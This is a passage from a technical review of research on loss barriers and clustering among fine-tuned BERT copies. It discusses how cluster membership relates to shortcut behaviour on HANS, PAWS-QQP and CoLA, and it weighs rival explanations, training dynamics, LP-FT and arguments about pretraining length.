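The difference of 0.012 is fairly consistent, because the copies within each cluster score almost the same (standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.004), so Juneja and colleagues found that the cluster predicts the PAWS-QQP score well. But the difference is tiny. The evaluation set has 677 pairs, and for a model that calls 600 of them duplicates, 0.012 amounts to about five more correctly identified duplicates.

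Both clusters also score below a model that takes little account of word order. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) trained such a model on QQP in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*. Their bag-of-words model compares only the words and the pairs of adjacent words in the two questions, and it had an accuracy of 28.21% and an F1 of 0.440 on PAWS-QQP. If 191 of the 677 pairs are duplicates, a model that calls every pair a duplicate would get the same scores, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.2821.

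Chen and colleagues' own BERT had an accuracy of 32.94% and an F1 of 0.427. Because the set has 191 duplicates, these two numbers determine how many pairs of each kind it classified correctly. It labeled as non-duplicates 54 of the 486 pairs that are not duplicates (11.1%) and 22 of the 191 that are (11.5%), so its non-duplicate labels were unrelated to whether the questions meant the same thing. Chen and colleagues also paired each PAWS-QQP question with itself, and BERT labeled 7.4% of these identical pairs as non-duplicates.

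This makes the difference between the clusters hard to interpret, because F1 can change without any change in a model's ability to use word order. On these 677 pairs, a model that answered "not a duplicate" at random for 4% of the pairs would have an F1 of about 0.436, and one that did so for 15% would have about 0.424. These values match the means of the two clusters. The larger cluster may therefore just answer "duplicate" more often, in which case it would follow word overlap more closely than the other cluster. It may also be slightly better at using word order. Separate accuracies on the duplicates and the non-duplicates, like those McCoy and colleagues report for HANS, would distinguish the two explanations.

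Juneja and colleagues doubted that PAWS-QQP captures what separates the clusters, because a copy's convexity gaps were more closely related to its score on ordinary QQP pairs than to its score on PAWS-QQP.

### Grammatical acceptability

The third task is to judge whether a single sentence is acceptable English. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, where authors routinely mark which sentences a native speaker would accept. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable and "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not.

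CoLA has an in-domain test, with sentences from the same 17 publications as the training data, and an out-of-domain test, with sentences from six other publications. The out-of-domain sentences cover topics such as passives and relative clauses, so a model has to recognise kinds of unacceptable sentences that it may not have seen in training. Unlike HANS-LO and PAWS-QQP, the out-of-domain test does not target a particular shortcut. A low score means that a model's knowledge transfers poorly, but it doesn't identify the rule that the model follows instead.

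About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a model could get about 70% accuracy by accepting everything. Warstadt and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a model's answers correlate with the correct ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and answers unrelated to the correct ones score 0 on average, however common each answer is. Five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, averaged an MCC of 0.697 on a sample of 200 sentences.

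Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 copies on CoLA and found almost no barriers between them. All the substantial convexity gaps involved one copy, so clustering put it in a group of its own. Its in-domain score was no better than the others', but it had the highest out-of-domain score of the 48, an MCC of 0.576, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of 0.537 for the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that copies with different behaviour are disconnected on CoLA too.

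One disconnected copy is enough to show that a barrier is possible on this task, but not that barriers usually accompany a difference in behaviour. If the barrier had nothing to do with the score, that copy would still have had a 1 in 48 chance (about 2%) of scoring best, and the same chance of scoring worst, which would have been equally notable. The MCC difference of 0.039 also amounts to only eight or nine of the 516 sentences in the out-of-domain set that Juneja and colleagues used, for a model that accepts about as many of them as the linguists did.

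A copy disconnected from the majority doesn't necessarily behave worse. On MNLI the minority did worse on HANS-LO, but on CoLA the only outlier did better than all the other copies.

For this task, Juneja and colleagues also replaced Google's training script with one from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and the code to train them, because the barriers between CoLA copies were more pronounced with it. This is a sensible choice for studying barriers, but it means that the CoLA result can't be used to estimate how often barriers appear in ordinary fine-tuning. The three tasks are also harder to compare, because the CoLA copies trained for six passes through the data instead of three, and without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. All 48 copies started with the same classifier head and differed only in the order of the training examples, so the order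 alone was enough to put one copy on the other side of a barrier.

Other runs may not reproduce the outlier, and Juneja and colleagues say chance probably decides whether a second cluster appears. If the true rate is one copy in 48, a new set of 48 copies would contain no outlier about 36% of the time.

### What comparing finished copies can establish

The evidence from all three tasks is observational. The researchers varied the seed (or on CoLA only the order of the examples), then looked at which cluster each copy ended up in and how it behaved. They did not assign copies to clusters. Knowing a copy's cluster helps predict its HANS-LO score, but this association doesn't show that the barrier keeps a copy from learning a better rule. Something early in training, such as which examples came first, could determine both the cluster and the rule.

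The seeds vary only the fine-tuning, because all 248 copies started from the same pretrained BERT weights. McCoy and colleagues expected that copies might differ even more if pretraining were also repeated. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among copies of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining. The association has therefore been shown for only one set of pretrained weights, and even there its strength varies, from a threefold difference in accuracy on HANS-LO to a difference of 0.012 in F1 on PAWS-QQP.

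Researchers also chose the names of the behaviours. McCoy and colleagues picked three shortcuts before they tested any model, and Juneja and colleagues could only compare the clusters on shortcuts that someone had written a test for. The clusters may differ mainly in some other way that happens to affect those tests, but they left the search for a better description to future work. The label "generalising" also depends on the test. Juneja and colleagues gave it to copies that did well on HANS-LO, but a researcher who had only the constituent pairs would have given it to copies in the smaller cluster.

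## How well cluster membership predicts behaviour, against rival explanations

The copies of BERT in the smaller MNLI cluster do worse on HANS-LO than most copies in the larger one, but cluster membership could be a proxy for something simpler. The copies in the smaller cluster might be worse at the task in general, sit in narrow dips in the loss, or lie far from the others in weight space. The barrier between the clusters could also arise because transformers such as BERT can store the same function in many different sets of weights.

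### General quality

The clusters might just separate better models from worse ones. Models that do better on the standard test usually do better on unusual inputs too, and Entezari and colleagues found larger barriers between networks with higher test error. The in-domain scores give this explanation some support. The larger cluster has a mean accuracy of 84.4% on MNLI, against 83.9% for the smaller one, and a mean F1 score of 0.879 on QQP, against 0.872.

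These differences are tiny, but so are the differences among copies in the same cluster. To compare tests with different scales, Juneja and colleagues divided the difference between the cluster means by the standard deviation of the larger cluster. They also computed a stricter measure, which replaces the smaller cluster's mean with the score of its best copy. When this is large, even the best copy in the smaller cluster scores far below the larger cluster's mean.

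| Task | Test | Difference between the means, in standard deviations | Difference from the smaller cluster's best copy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | In-domain accuracy | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | HANS-LO accuracy | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP | In-domain F1 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP F1 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA | In-domain MCC | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA | Out-of-domain MCC | −2.60 | −2.60 |

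The CoLA values are the same in both columns because the smaller cluster has only one copy, and the out-of-domain value is negative because that copy did better than the rest. Juneja and colleagues give the in-domain separation on CoLA as 0.6 in their text, but the means and standard deviation give 0.06. CoLA is the only task where the outlier differs clearly from the rest out of domain but not in domain, though this is based on a single copy.

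On MNLI, the difference between the means is larger in domain, but the stricter measure is larger on HANS-LO. Juneja and colleagues rely on the stricter measure to argue that cluster membership is more informative about HANS-LO performance than about general quality. The in-domain figures, however, were calculated from numbers rounded to three decimals. The 2.50 is a difference of 0.005 divided by a standard deviation of 0.002, and the unrounded values could give anything from 1.6 to 4.0. The 1.00 could likewise be anything from 0.4 to 2.0. Rounding hardly changes the HANS-LO figures, but the in-domain ranges are wide enough that it is unclear which test separates the clusters better on either measure.

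On HANS-LO, scores vary about three times as much in the larger cluster as in the smaller one, so dividing the difference in means by the larger standard deviation makes the separation look small. A fairer measure uses both spreads, such as the probability that a random copy from the larger cluster scores higher than a random copy from the smaller one. If the scores are normally distributed, this probability is about 96% for both MNLI accuracy and HANS-LO. For QQP, it is 99.9% in domain and 97% on PAWS-QQP. In-domain scores therefore separate the clusters as well as the diagnostic set does for MNLI, and better for QQP.

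The comparison can also use the continuous cluster score, which measures how firmly each copy belongs to its cluster. The sign of a correlation with this score depends only on which centre comes first, so only the size matters. Juneja and colleagues report correlations of 0.74 with MNLI accuracy and 0.67 with HANS-LO accuracy, and for QQP, 0.86 with in-domain accuracy and 0.64 with PAWS-QQP accuracy.

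The in-domain correlations have an unfair advantage because the in-domain scores and the convexity gaps come from the same validation sets, as the official test sets are not public. McCoy and colleagues found that two copies give different labels to about 7% of the 9,815 MNLI validation pairs. On another 9,815 pairs from the same sources, the difference in accuracy between two copies would typically change by up to 0.27 percentage points, which is more than the standard deviation within a cluster (0.2). Much of the variation in MNLI accuracy may therefore depend on which pairs happen to be in the set. The gaps are measured on a sample of the same pairs, so they may share some of that chance variation.

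Even if the in-domain correlation is taken at face value, MNLI accuracy cannot explain the link between the clusters and HANS-LO. Across the hundred copies, MNLI accuracy and HANS-LO accuracy correlate at 0.49. If the cluster score were related to HANS-LO only through MNLI accuracy, its correlation with HANS-LO should be about 0.74 × 0.49, or 0.36, but it is 0.67. The standard formula for the correlation between two quantities s and h when a third quantity m is held fixed is

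r(s, h given m) = (r(s, h) − r(s, m) × r(h, m)) / √((1 − r(s, m)²) × (1 − r(h, m)²)).

With MNLI accuracy held fixed, the correlation between cluster score and HANS-LO accuracy is about 0.53. With the cluster score held fixed instead, the correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS-LO accuracy is about −0.01. On MNLI, then, in-domain accuracy adds almost nothing to the cluster score in predicting HANS-LO accuracy. The calculation assumes linear relationships, and it does not hold model quality completely fixed, because MNLI accuracy is a noisy measure of quality. The result is still evidence against general quality being the whole explanation on MNLI.

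Juneja and colleagues cite the negative correlation between accuracy on the constituent pairs and accuracy on MNLI (−0.33) as evidence that the clusters differ in awareness of syntax and not in quality. But a copy that has learned less grammar could be slightly worse on MNLI, worse on HANS-LO, and less able to use the constituent shortcut. In that case, "quality" and "awareness of syntax" would describe the same difference. There is no similar argument for QQP, and general quality remains a good explanation of its clusters.

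### Sharp minima

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly when the weights change a little. Researchers have long suspected that models in sharp minima generalise worse, although the evidence is disputed. If the copies that rely on word overlap were in sharper minima, the lines from them to other copies would cross a barrier for a reason unrelated to the copies' rules.

Juneja and colleagues tested this with a standard definition of sharpness. It allows each weight w to change by up to ε(|w| + 1), where ε is 0.00001, so a weight of 0.5 can change by 0.000015. Within these limits, a search looks for the combination of changes that increases the loss the most. The sharpness is

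100 × (highest loss found − original loss) / (1 + original loss).

For example, if the loss can rise from 0.40 to 0.44, the sharpness is about 2.9. The hundred copies had values between roughly 2.4 and 3.1. The correlation between sharpness and HANS-LO accuracy was only 0.24, so sharpness accounts for about 6% of the variance in accuracy between copies, compared with about 45% for the cluster score.

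That is one definition of sharpness with one limit on the size of the changes, so a different choice might have worked better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several definitions, including the worst and the average increase in loss, each with three limits. It measured sharpness on BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and compared it with the models' errors on the non-entailed pairs for the three HANS heuristics. None of these measures predicted how well a model generalised, and in some cases the sharper models made slightly fewer errors out of domain.

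The MNLI loss stays low on the lines between two copies with low HANS-LO scores, which also doesn't fit the explanation that steep walls around those copies cause the barriers. If they did, these lines should have the highest barriers, because there would be a wall at both ends.

### Distance and other measures

Euclidean distance is a more serious rival explanation. It is the straight-line distance between two models in weight space, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights. Calculating it doesn't require any data or running the models.

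Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering with Euclidean distance and with two other measures of the line between two models. The table gives the absolute correlation between the resulting score and results on the diagnostic set. It also includes sharpness for comparison, although sharpness is a property of a single model and involves no clustering.

| Measure | HANS-LO | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
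| Convexity gap, validation loss | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Convexity gap, training loss | 0.70 | not reported |
| Area under the loss curve | 0.67 | not reported |
| Euclidean distance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Barrier height | 0.50 | not reported |
| Sharpness | 0.24 | not reported |

Distance predicts behaviour almost as well as the convexity gap on HANS-LO and clearly better on PAWS-QQP. The difference on HANS-LO is too small to matter much, because with a hundred copies, a measured correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value between about 0.55 and 0.77.

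Juneja and colleagues suggest that the basins might trap copies in a way that pushes them apart, and that the distance between copies might then be what most determines their strategies. They also consider an extreme possibility in which there are no separate basins and all the copies lie around the foot of a single round hill. The barrier between two copies would then depend only on how far apart they are, because the line between distant copies passes closer to the summit.

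They reply that distance rose more steeply with the convexity gap for pairs of copies from the same cluster than for pairs from different clusters, when they fitted a separate straight line to each group. If a single hill explained everything, they argue, the relationship should be the same for both.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a single hill also produces different slopes. Suppose the copies lie on a circle of radius 1 around the summit, and the loss at distance r from the summit is H(1 − r²) above the loss of the copies. The midpoint between two copies at distance d from each other has r² = 1 − d²/4, so the gap is H × d²/4. If H is 1, pairs at distances 0.2 and 0.4 have gaps of 0.01 and 0.04, while pairs at distances 0.6 and 0.8 have gaps of 0.09 and 0.16. The distance rises by 0.2 in both cases, but the gap rises by 0.03 in the first and 0.07 in the second. If distance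 is plotted against the gap, a straight line through the small gaps is more than twice as steep as one through the large gaps. Pairs within a cluster have the smaller gaps, so they would show the steeper slope even if there were only one hill.

A better test would compare pairs with the same gap to see whether those from different clusters are at a different distance. Juneja and colleagues concede that there is no stark division between the two kinds of pair. They also say the shape of the loss surface causes the distances, not the other way round. This is reasonable, because training follows the loss. But a researcher who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know the cause, and on QQP the distance takes less compute and is more accurate.

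A single hill in the loss surface does not explain why the fine-tuned copies of BERT gather in two groups instead of spreading evenly around it. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning takes BERT to two regions of weight space, which can be detected by either distance or loss.

The area under the loss curve predicts HANS-LO as well as the convexity gap does, even though it barely distinguishes a ridge from a bowl. This raises a similar doubt about whether the ridge itself matters. Juneja and colleagues computed the area after subtracting the lowest loss on the line from every point. Suppose two lines each have five evenly spaced losses. On one, the losses are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50, with a ridge in the middle. On the other, they are 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50, which form a bowl. The areas are close, at 0.0875 and 0.075, while the convexity gaps are 0.15 and 0. The convexity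 gap produces much more clearly separated groups, so it is more useful for showing that there are two clusters than for predicting a copy's score.

### Different weights for the same function

Juneja and colleagues applied weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues' method for reordering neurons, to the attention heads of their BERT copies and found that the neurons were already in the same order. However, besides reordering, a transformer's weights can change in many other ways without changing its function.

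An attention head is a part of the network that sets how much each word draws on the others. It multiplies a "query" computed from one word by a "key" computed from another, so the query and key weights affect the result only through their product. In a miniature head with one weight of each kind, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give a product of 6. Weights of −2 and −3 also give 6, so the two heads behave identically. Averaging the two heads makes both weights 0, and the blended head can't compare any words. Reordering neurons wouldn't fix this, because the head has only one.

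In a real head, the weights form matrices W_Q and W_K, which enter the calculation only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The weights that compute the head's output can be changed in the same way. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that, apart from rare exceptions, these changes and the reordering of whole heads are the only ones that preserve an attention layer's function.

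Tran and colleagues also show that the freedom depends on how a model represents word positions. Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which insert a rotation between the query and the key and so rule out most choices of M. BERT uses an older method that adds a position signal to the input, which leaves the freedom intact. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, and M is a 64 × 64 matrix, so its attention weights can move in about 1.2 million independent directions without changing its answers.

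For networks trained from scratch, these extra freedoms account for much of the barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69, and weight matching reduced it to 0.36. They then trained the alignment by repeatedly blending the two models near the halfway point, measuring the blend's loss, and adjusting the alignment to lower it. This reduced the barrier to 0.00 when the alignment could rotate the list of numbers that the layers pass to one another, but only to 0.45 when it could just reorder that list. For small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 1.57 with weight matching and to 0.41 with the trained alignment.

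Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, found that weight matching did much worse on larger models. They used separately pretrained models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models. For the 160-million-weight version, the barrier was 6.28 without alignment, 6.04 after weight matching, and 0.18 after a trained alignment that adjusted both models. For the 410-million-weight version, weight matching raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65, and the trained alignment lowered it to 0.37. Letting the training also reorder heads and neurons made no difference, so the improvement over weight matching came from rotations and other continuous changes. The trained alignment left a considerably higher barrier for OLMo, a seven-billion-weight model.

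Weight matching can find almost nothing to improve even when a much better alignment exists, so the check that Juneja and colleagues made is weak evidence about symmetries in general. Symmetries are still an unlikely explanation for the BERT clusters. All the copies start from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning should do little to move them in directions that don't affect the loss. Some drift is possible, because the optimiser that Juneja and colleagues used rescales the step for each weight and also shrinks the weights. But copies within a cluster have small gaps between them despite their different seeds, so ordinary drift does not seem to produce barriers. A symmetry could separate the clusters only if the twelve copies in the smaller one had all drifted in much the same way.

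A symmetry also can't explain why the clusters score differently on HANS-LO, since changing the weights along a symmetry does not change any of the model's answers. It is not yet known whether a trained alignment could remove the barrier between two copies that follow different rules. If it could, the lack of a barrier after alignment would not show that two models share a rule. Theus and colleagues and Li and Shen measured the loss of their blends on data similar to the training data, so their results do not answer this question. Running their alignment on copies from the two BERT clusters, and then testing the aligned models and their blends on HANS-LO, would answer it.

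### What membership predicts about one new copy

If a researcher fine-tunes BERT on MNLI again with a new seed, the best guess for the new copy's HANS-LO accuracy, without other information, is 28%, the mean of all hundred copies. The standard deviation is 12 points, so about 95% of copies should fall between 3% and 52%.

If the new copy is in the smaller cluster, the best guess for its HANS-LO accuracy drops to 10%, and the range narrows to between 3% and 16%. This prediction is useful because the copy almost certainly relies on word overlap. If the copy is in the larger cluster, the best guess rises only to 30%, and the range is still 8% to 52%. The researcher has then learned very little about the copy, which most likely also gets most of the HANS-LO pairs wrong.

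Most of the spread in HANS-LO accuracy is inside the larger cluster. We calculate from the cluster means, standard deviations and sizes that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy. The continuous score accounts for more (45%) because it also uses each copy's position within its cluster. Juneja and colleagues noticed that copies in the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one if they are near the boundary.

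A researcher who wants a copy that scores above 30% has about a 44% chance of picking one at random, if the larger cluster's scores follow a bell curve. Discarding the smaller cluster first raises the chance to about 50%. Cluster membership can therefore rule out some of the worst copies, but it is a poor way to select a good one.

For QQP, cluster membership predicts behaviour more precisely, but the difference between the clusters matters much less. A new copy should have an F1 on PAWS-QQP of about 0.424 ± 0.008 if it is in the smaller cluster and about 0.436 ± 0.010 if it is in the larger one. The copy's F1 on ordinary QQP pairs would already be a good guide to its cluster, because even the best copy in the smaller cluster scores five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean.

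### Cost and use as a diagnostic test

The method needs neither unusual inputs nor a held-out test set. Gaps on the MNLI training loss predict HANS-LO slightly better (0.70) than gaps on the validation loss (0.67). The method also needs few examples per blend, since 256 gave the same clusters as 512.

The main drawback of predicting behaviour from cluster membership is the number of copies it requires. Measuring the gaps takes only about 83 seconds per pair, but fine-tuning the hundred QQP copies took around 500 GPU hours. A researcher could use fewer copies, but about 12% of MNLI copies belong to the smaller cluster, so a set of ten would contain none of them 28% of the time. Having a 90% chance of including at least one would require 18 copies. Measuring the gaps between 18 copies would take about three and a half hours, and fine-tuning them would take about 90 hours at the QQP rate.

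If a suitable diagnostic set exists, running it takes far less computation than finding a copy's cluster. HANS-LO has 5,000 non-entailed pairs, so testing a new copy takes 5,000 answers. Finding its cluster by comparing it with a hundred existing copies means testing nine blends on the line to each one, with 512 examples per blend. That takes about 460,000 answers and gives a less accurate estimate of the same score.

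Without a diagnostic set, the gaps can show that there are two kinds of copy, but not which rule either kind follows. A researcher could run a few copies of each kind on a large amount of unlabelled text, collect the inputs on which the two kinds consistently disagree, and look for what those inputs have in common. This could suggest a shortcut that nobody had thought to test, but Juneja and colleagues did not try it.

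## What training time, pretraining and the fine-tuning recipe change

Fine-tuning a hundred copies of BERT takes hundreds of GPU hours, and the comparisons described so far start only after every copy has finished. If researchers could predict early in a run which cluster the copy will end up in, they could stop the runs headed for the unwanted cluster. A different pretrained model or training recipe might prevent that cluster from forming.

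### Movement between clusters during fine-tuning

Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps between all pairs of the hundred QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on. Copies near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one. The researchers concluded that the basins are separate low points that can trap a training run, and that an early measurement could show which heuristic the finished copy will follow.

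The central copies may also have stayed put because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Google's recipe raises it over the first tenth of training and then lowers it in a straight line to zero. The last third of training accounts for only about an eighth of the run's summed learning rate, so a copy has about an eighth of its total movement left when it starts the last of its three passes through the data. It may stay in its cluster because something traps it, or because its steps have become too small for it to leave. Raising the learning rate again at the end and continuing to train would distinguish the two explanations.

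The measurement also tracked the copies' positions, not their behaviour. It therefore doesn't show behavioural commitment, which means that a run has settled on one rule and more training of the same kind won't change it. Showing commitment on QQP would require each copy's PAWS-QQP score at each stage. Even then the effect would be hard to see, because the finished clusters differ by only 0.012 in F1. MNLI would be a better task for this, since HANS-LO accuracy differs threefold between its clusters.

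A more direct test would copy the method that Frankle and colleagues used on image classifiers, continuing the training of a half-trained BERT several times with different orders of examples. If all the continuations reached the same cluster and made the same mistakes on HANS, the model had already settled on its rule when the runs split. Repeating the test from earlier and earlier starting points would show when the model settles on its rule. Juneja and colleagues did not run this test or report how often a copy's early cluster matched its final one.

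Their result suggests that an early reading of which cluster a copy will end up in should be fairly reliable for copies deep inside a cluster and unreliable for those near the boundary. Because copies reportedly drift from the smaller cluster to the larger, an early count would also overstate the smaller cluster's final size. To save compute, someone could stop the runs deep inside the unwanted cluster and let the borderline ones finish.

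### Confinement without a loss barrier

Training can go around a barrier on the straight line between two copies. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between bad and good copies. They adjusted the shape of one path for about 720 training steps, roughly a quarter of one pass through MNLI. Why, then, don't ordinary runs move along these paths?

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) proposes that the curvature of the loss holds them back. One can picture a valley with a level floor and walls that are steep in the middle and gentle at both ends. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise keeps pushing the run up the walls. Where a wall gets gentler along the valley, it also slopes slightly toward the gentle end. Each time the run rolls back down, it therefore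 moves a little in that direction, even though the floor is flat.

In their simplest model the loss is

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the floor, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. If the noise has strength T, the average value of x² is T/g(y). The average push along the valley is then

−½ g′(y) × T/g(y),

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls get steeper. The minus sign means that the push is toward gentler walls. (The paper's own formula lacks the ½, which changes the strength of the push but not its direction.) Without noise, T is zero and the push disappears. The researchers call it an entropic force, after the similar forces that heat produces in physics.

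With one sideways direction the effect is weak. If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the run spends half as much time on a stretch in the middle as on an equal stretch at an end. But a network has many sideways directions, and their effects multiply. With ten such directions, the run spends about a thousandth as much time in the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the whole range of curvatures they estimated shifted upward along one path between two trained networks, which means that many directions contribute.

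They tested the idea on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They used an algorithm to find low-loss paths between pairs of networks. Along these paths, the curvature rose sharply while the loss stayed flat or was even lower than at the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and continued training, returning the weights to the path after every few steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even though the loss was slightly higher there. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it. It was also stronger with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning errors into weight changes) closely related to AdamW, which is used to train BERT.

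Curvature also rose on straight lines between connected networks. Di Carlo and colleagues trained networks together and then split them. As they moved the split later, the loss barrier between the finished networks shrank quickly, but the rise in curvature persisted at later splits. So a flat loss between two models doesn't mean that ordinary training could turn one into the other. By the same reasoning, a run could be committed to a rule with no loss barrier around it, and the convexity gap would not show this.

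We don't know whether this happens in fine-tuned language models, because all the experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch. The result also depends on holding the networks to the path, since training otherwise moved them off it in other directions. Measuring the curvature along the curved paths between BERT copies would be an easy first check.

### Training the classifier head first

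The fine-tuning recipe can remove the clusters. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed linear probing then full fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains only the classifier head while the pretrained weights are frozen, then trains the whole network. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning distorts what the network learned in pretraining.

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT copies on MNLI this way. The convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear division into clusters disappeared, although one mild outlier remained.

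The reason lies in the mathematics of the first stage. With BERT frozen, each sentence pair gives a fixed list z of 768 numbers. The head has one list of weights for each answer, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the score of an answer is the product w·z. If the correct answer is number y, the loss on that pair is

log(exp(w₁·z) + exp(w₂·z) + exp(w₃·z)) − w_y·z.

The logarithm is a convex function of the scores, the scores are linear in the weights, and the last term is linear too. The loss on each example, and its average over any set of examples, is therefore convex in the head's weights. This means the loss on the straight line between any two heads never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Every convexity gap at this stage is zero for any seeds, and runs that start from different random heads move toward the same lowest loss.

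The second stage isn't convex, so barriers could still form there. But the copies enter it from nearly the same point, which probably matters because training computes the corrections to BERT's weights by passing the error back through the head. If the head is random, the first corrections move BERT's internal features in a direction that depends on the seed. After the first stage the heads are alike, so the corrections are too, and only the order of the examples still differs between runs. That order can be enough to produce a barrier, as it was for the CoLA copies, and it may also have caused the outlier that remained under LP-FT.

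The copies' behaviour changed much less than the gaps did. Juneja and colleagues describe only a slight shift in the distribution of HANS-LO scores. This fits the earlier finding that most of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy lies within the larger cluster, where there are no large barriers. Small gaps between LP-FT copies therefore don't show that the copies handle word overlap equally well.

LP-FT makes ensembles less useful. An ensemble lets several models vote, and it gains accuracy only where their mistakes differ. If three copies were each wrong on 16% of pairs, independently of one another, two or more would be wrong on only about 7%. If they made identical mistakes, the vote would also be wrong on 16%. Real copies of BERT are already far from independent, and Juneja and colleagues point out that LP-FT makes them even more alike, so an ensemble of them has less to gain. But copies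 without barriers between them are safer to average weight by weight.

### Longer pretraining

The RoBERTa copies formed no clear clusters. After fine-tuning on MNLI, they did clearly better on HANS-LO than the BERT copies, but the gaps that Juneja and colleagues measured between RoBERTa copies were about as large as those between BERT copies.

So in RoBERTa barriers exist without clusters. This could happen if each copy settled in its own low-loss region, at a similar distance from all the others. A large barrier between two BERT copies usually means that they are in different clusters, and researchers know how those clusters behave, but a large barrier between two RoBERTa copies can't be interpreted this way.

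Juneja and colleagues suggest that clustering may be a sign that a model could still benefit from longer pretraining. The comparison with RoBERTa can't establish this, because RoBERTa also had a slightly different training objective and different settings. In *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, a Stanford student project, Thaman claims that more pretraining and longer fine-tuning both bring copies closer together. The project adds little evidence because it compared only two seeds per model, used a tenth of the data, and reported how much the gaps fell during fine-tuning but not their final size.

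### Kirk's argument about unfinished pretraining

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk uses these results to make a prediction about much larger models. He calls a training process path-dependent if irrelevant details, such as the order of the examples, change the outcome.

1. Copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds are often disconnected and generalise differently.
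2. Copies of RoBERTa and of T5, another language model, are connected.
3. RoBERTa and T5 had much longer pretraining than BERT, which had not converged when its pretraining stopped (more pretraining would still have improved it a good deal).
4. Developers train the largest language models on a single pass through their data, so these models haven't converged either.
5. Fine-tuning the largest models is therefore probably path-dependent, and different runs will generalise in different ways.

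His explanation is that a pretrained model contains many features that could serve the new task, and many combinations of them work equally well on ordinary inputs. Longer pretraining may make one combination stand out, so that every fine-tuning run uses it. He predicted that models trained on more data for their size, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA, would fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3 or PaLM. If he is right, knowing the training process would not be enough to predict how a fine-tuned model generalises, and researchers would also have to study its internals. He also thought this variety could help, because someone who inspects models and rejects the bad ones needs some that pass. He labelled the argument speculative and said he wrote it in about two hours.

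The premise about RoBERTa is the weakest. Kirk cites Juneja and colleagues' appendix on RoBERTa as evidence that the copies are connected, but there they report that the clusters are missing and that the barriers are similar in size to BERT's.

His other evidence on RoBERTa is better. *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (Gueta, Venezian and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuned models with high performance lie in well-defined regions of weight space, and that any other model in those regions also performs well. Starting a new round of fine-tuning from the centre of such a region worked at least as well as starting from the pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets, with a reported average accuracy gain of 3.06.

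These results can be compatible with the barriers that Juneja and colleagues measured, because the convexity gap also counts ridges where the loss is lower than at both ends of the path. A region can therefore contain only good models and still have large convexity gaps between them. If RoBERTa's loss surface looks like this, its fine-tuned copies would be safe to average even though they lie in separate dips.

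For T5, Kirk relies on *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned pairs of copies of the base-sized T5 on MNLI and on a reading-comprehension task, and tested 24 blends between the copies in each pair. The copies were well connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, both when they saw the examples in different orders and when they started from different weights. They were also connected when each copy trained on a different half of MNLI, so the connection doesn't come from memorising the same examples. The connection was worse when one copy trained for longer than the other.

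Kirk wrote that he found this work less convincing because it trained only one pair of models for each experiment, but Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. Three pairs are still too few to reliably detect a minority cluster. Among the hundred BERT copies on MNLI, about 21% of pairs have one member in each cluster, so about half the time, none of three random pairs would show the barrier. If only one of the three did, averaging would reduce the barrier to a third of its height. Since the result held across two tasks and several kinds of variation, luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

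The T5 copies may be connected because T5 needs no new classifier head, rather than because of its longer pretraining. T5 writes its answer as text, and the copies in this experiment differed at the start only by random noise added to the pretrained weights. The LP-FT result suggests that a random head is one source of BERT's barriers.

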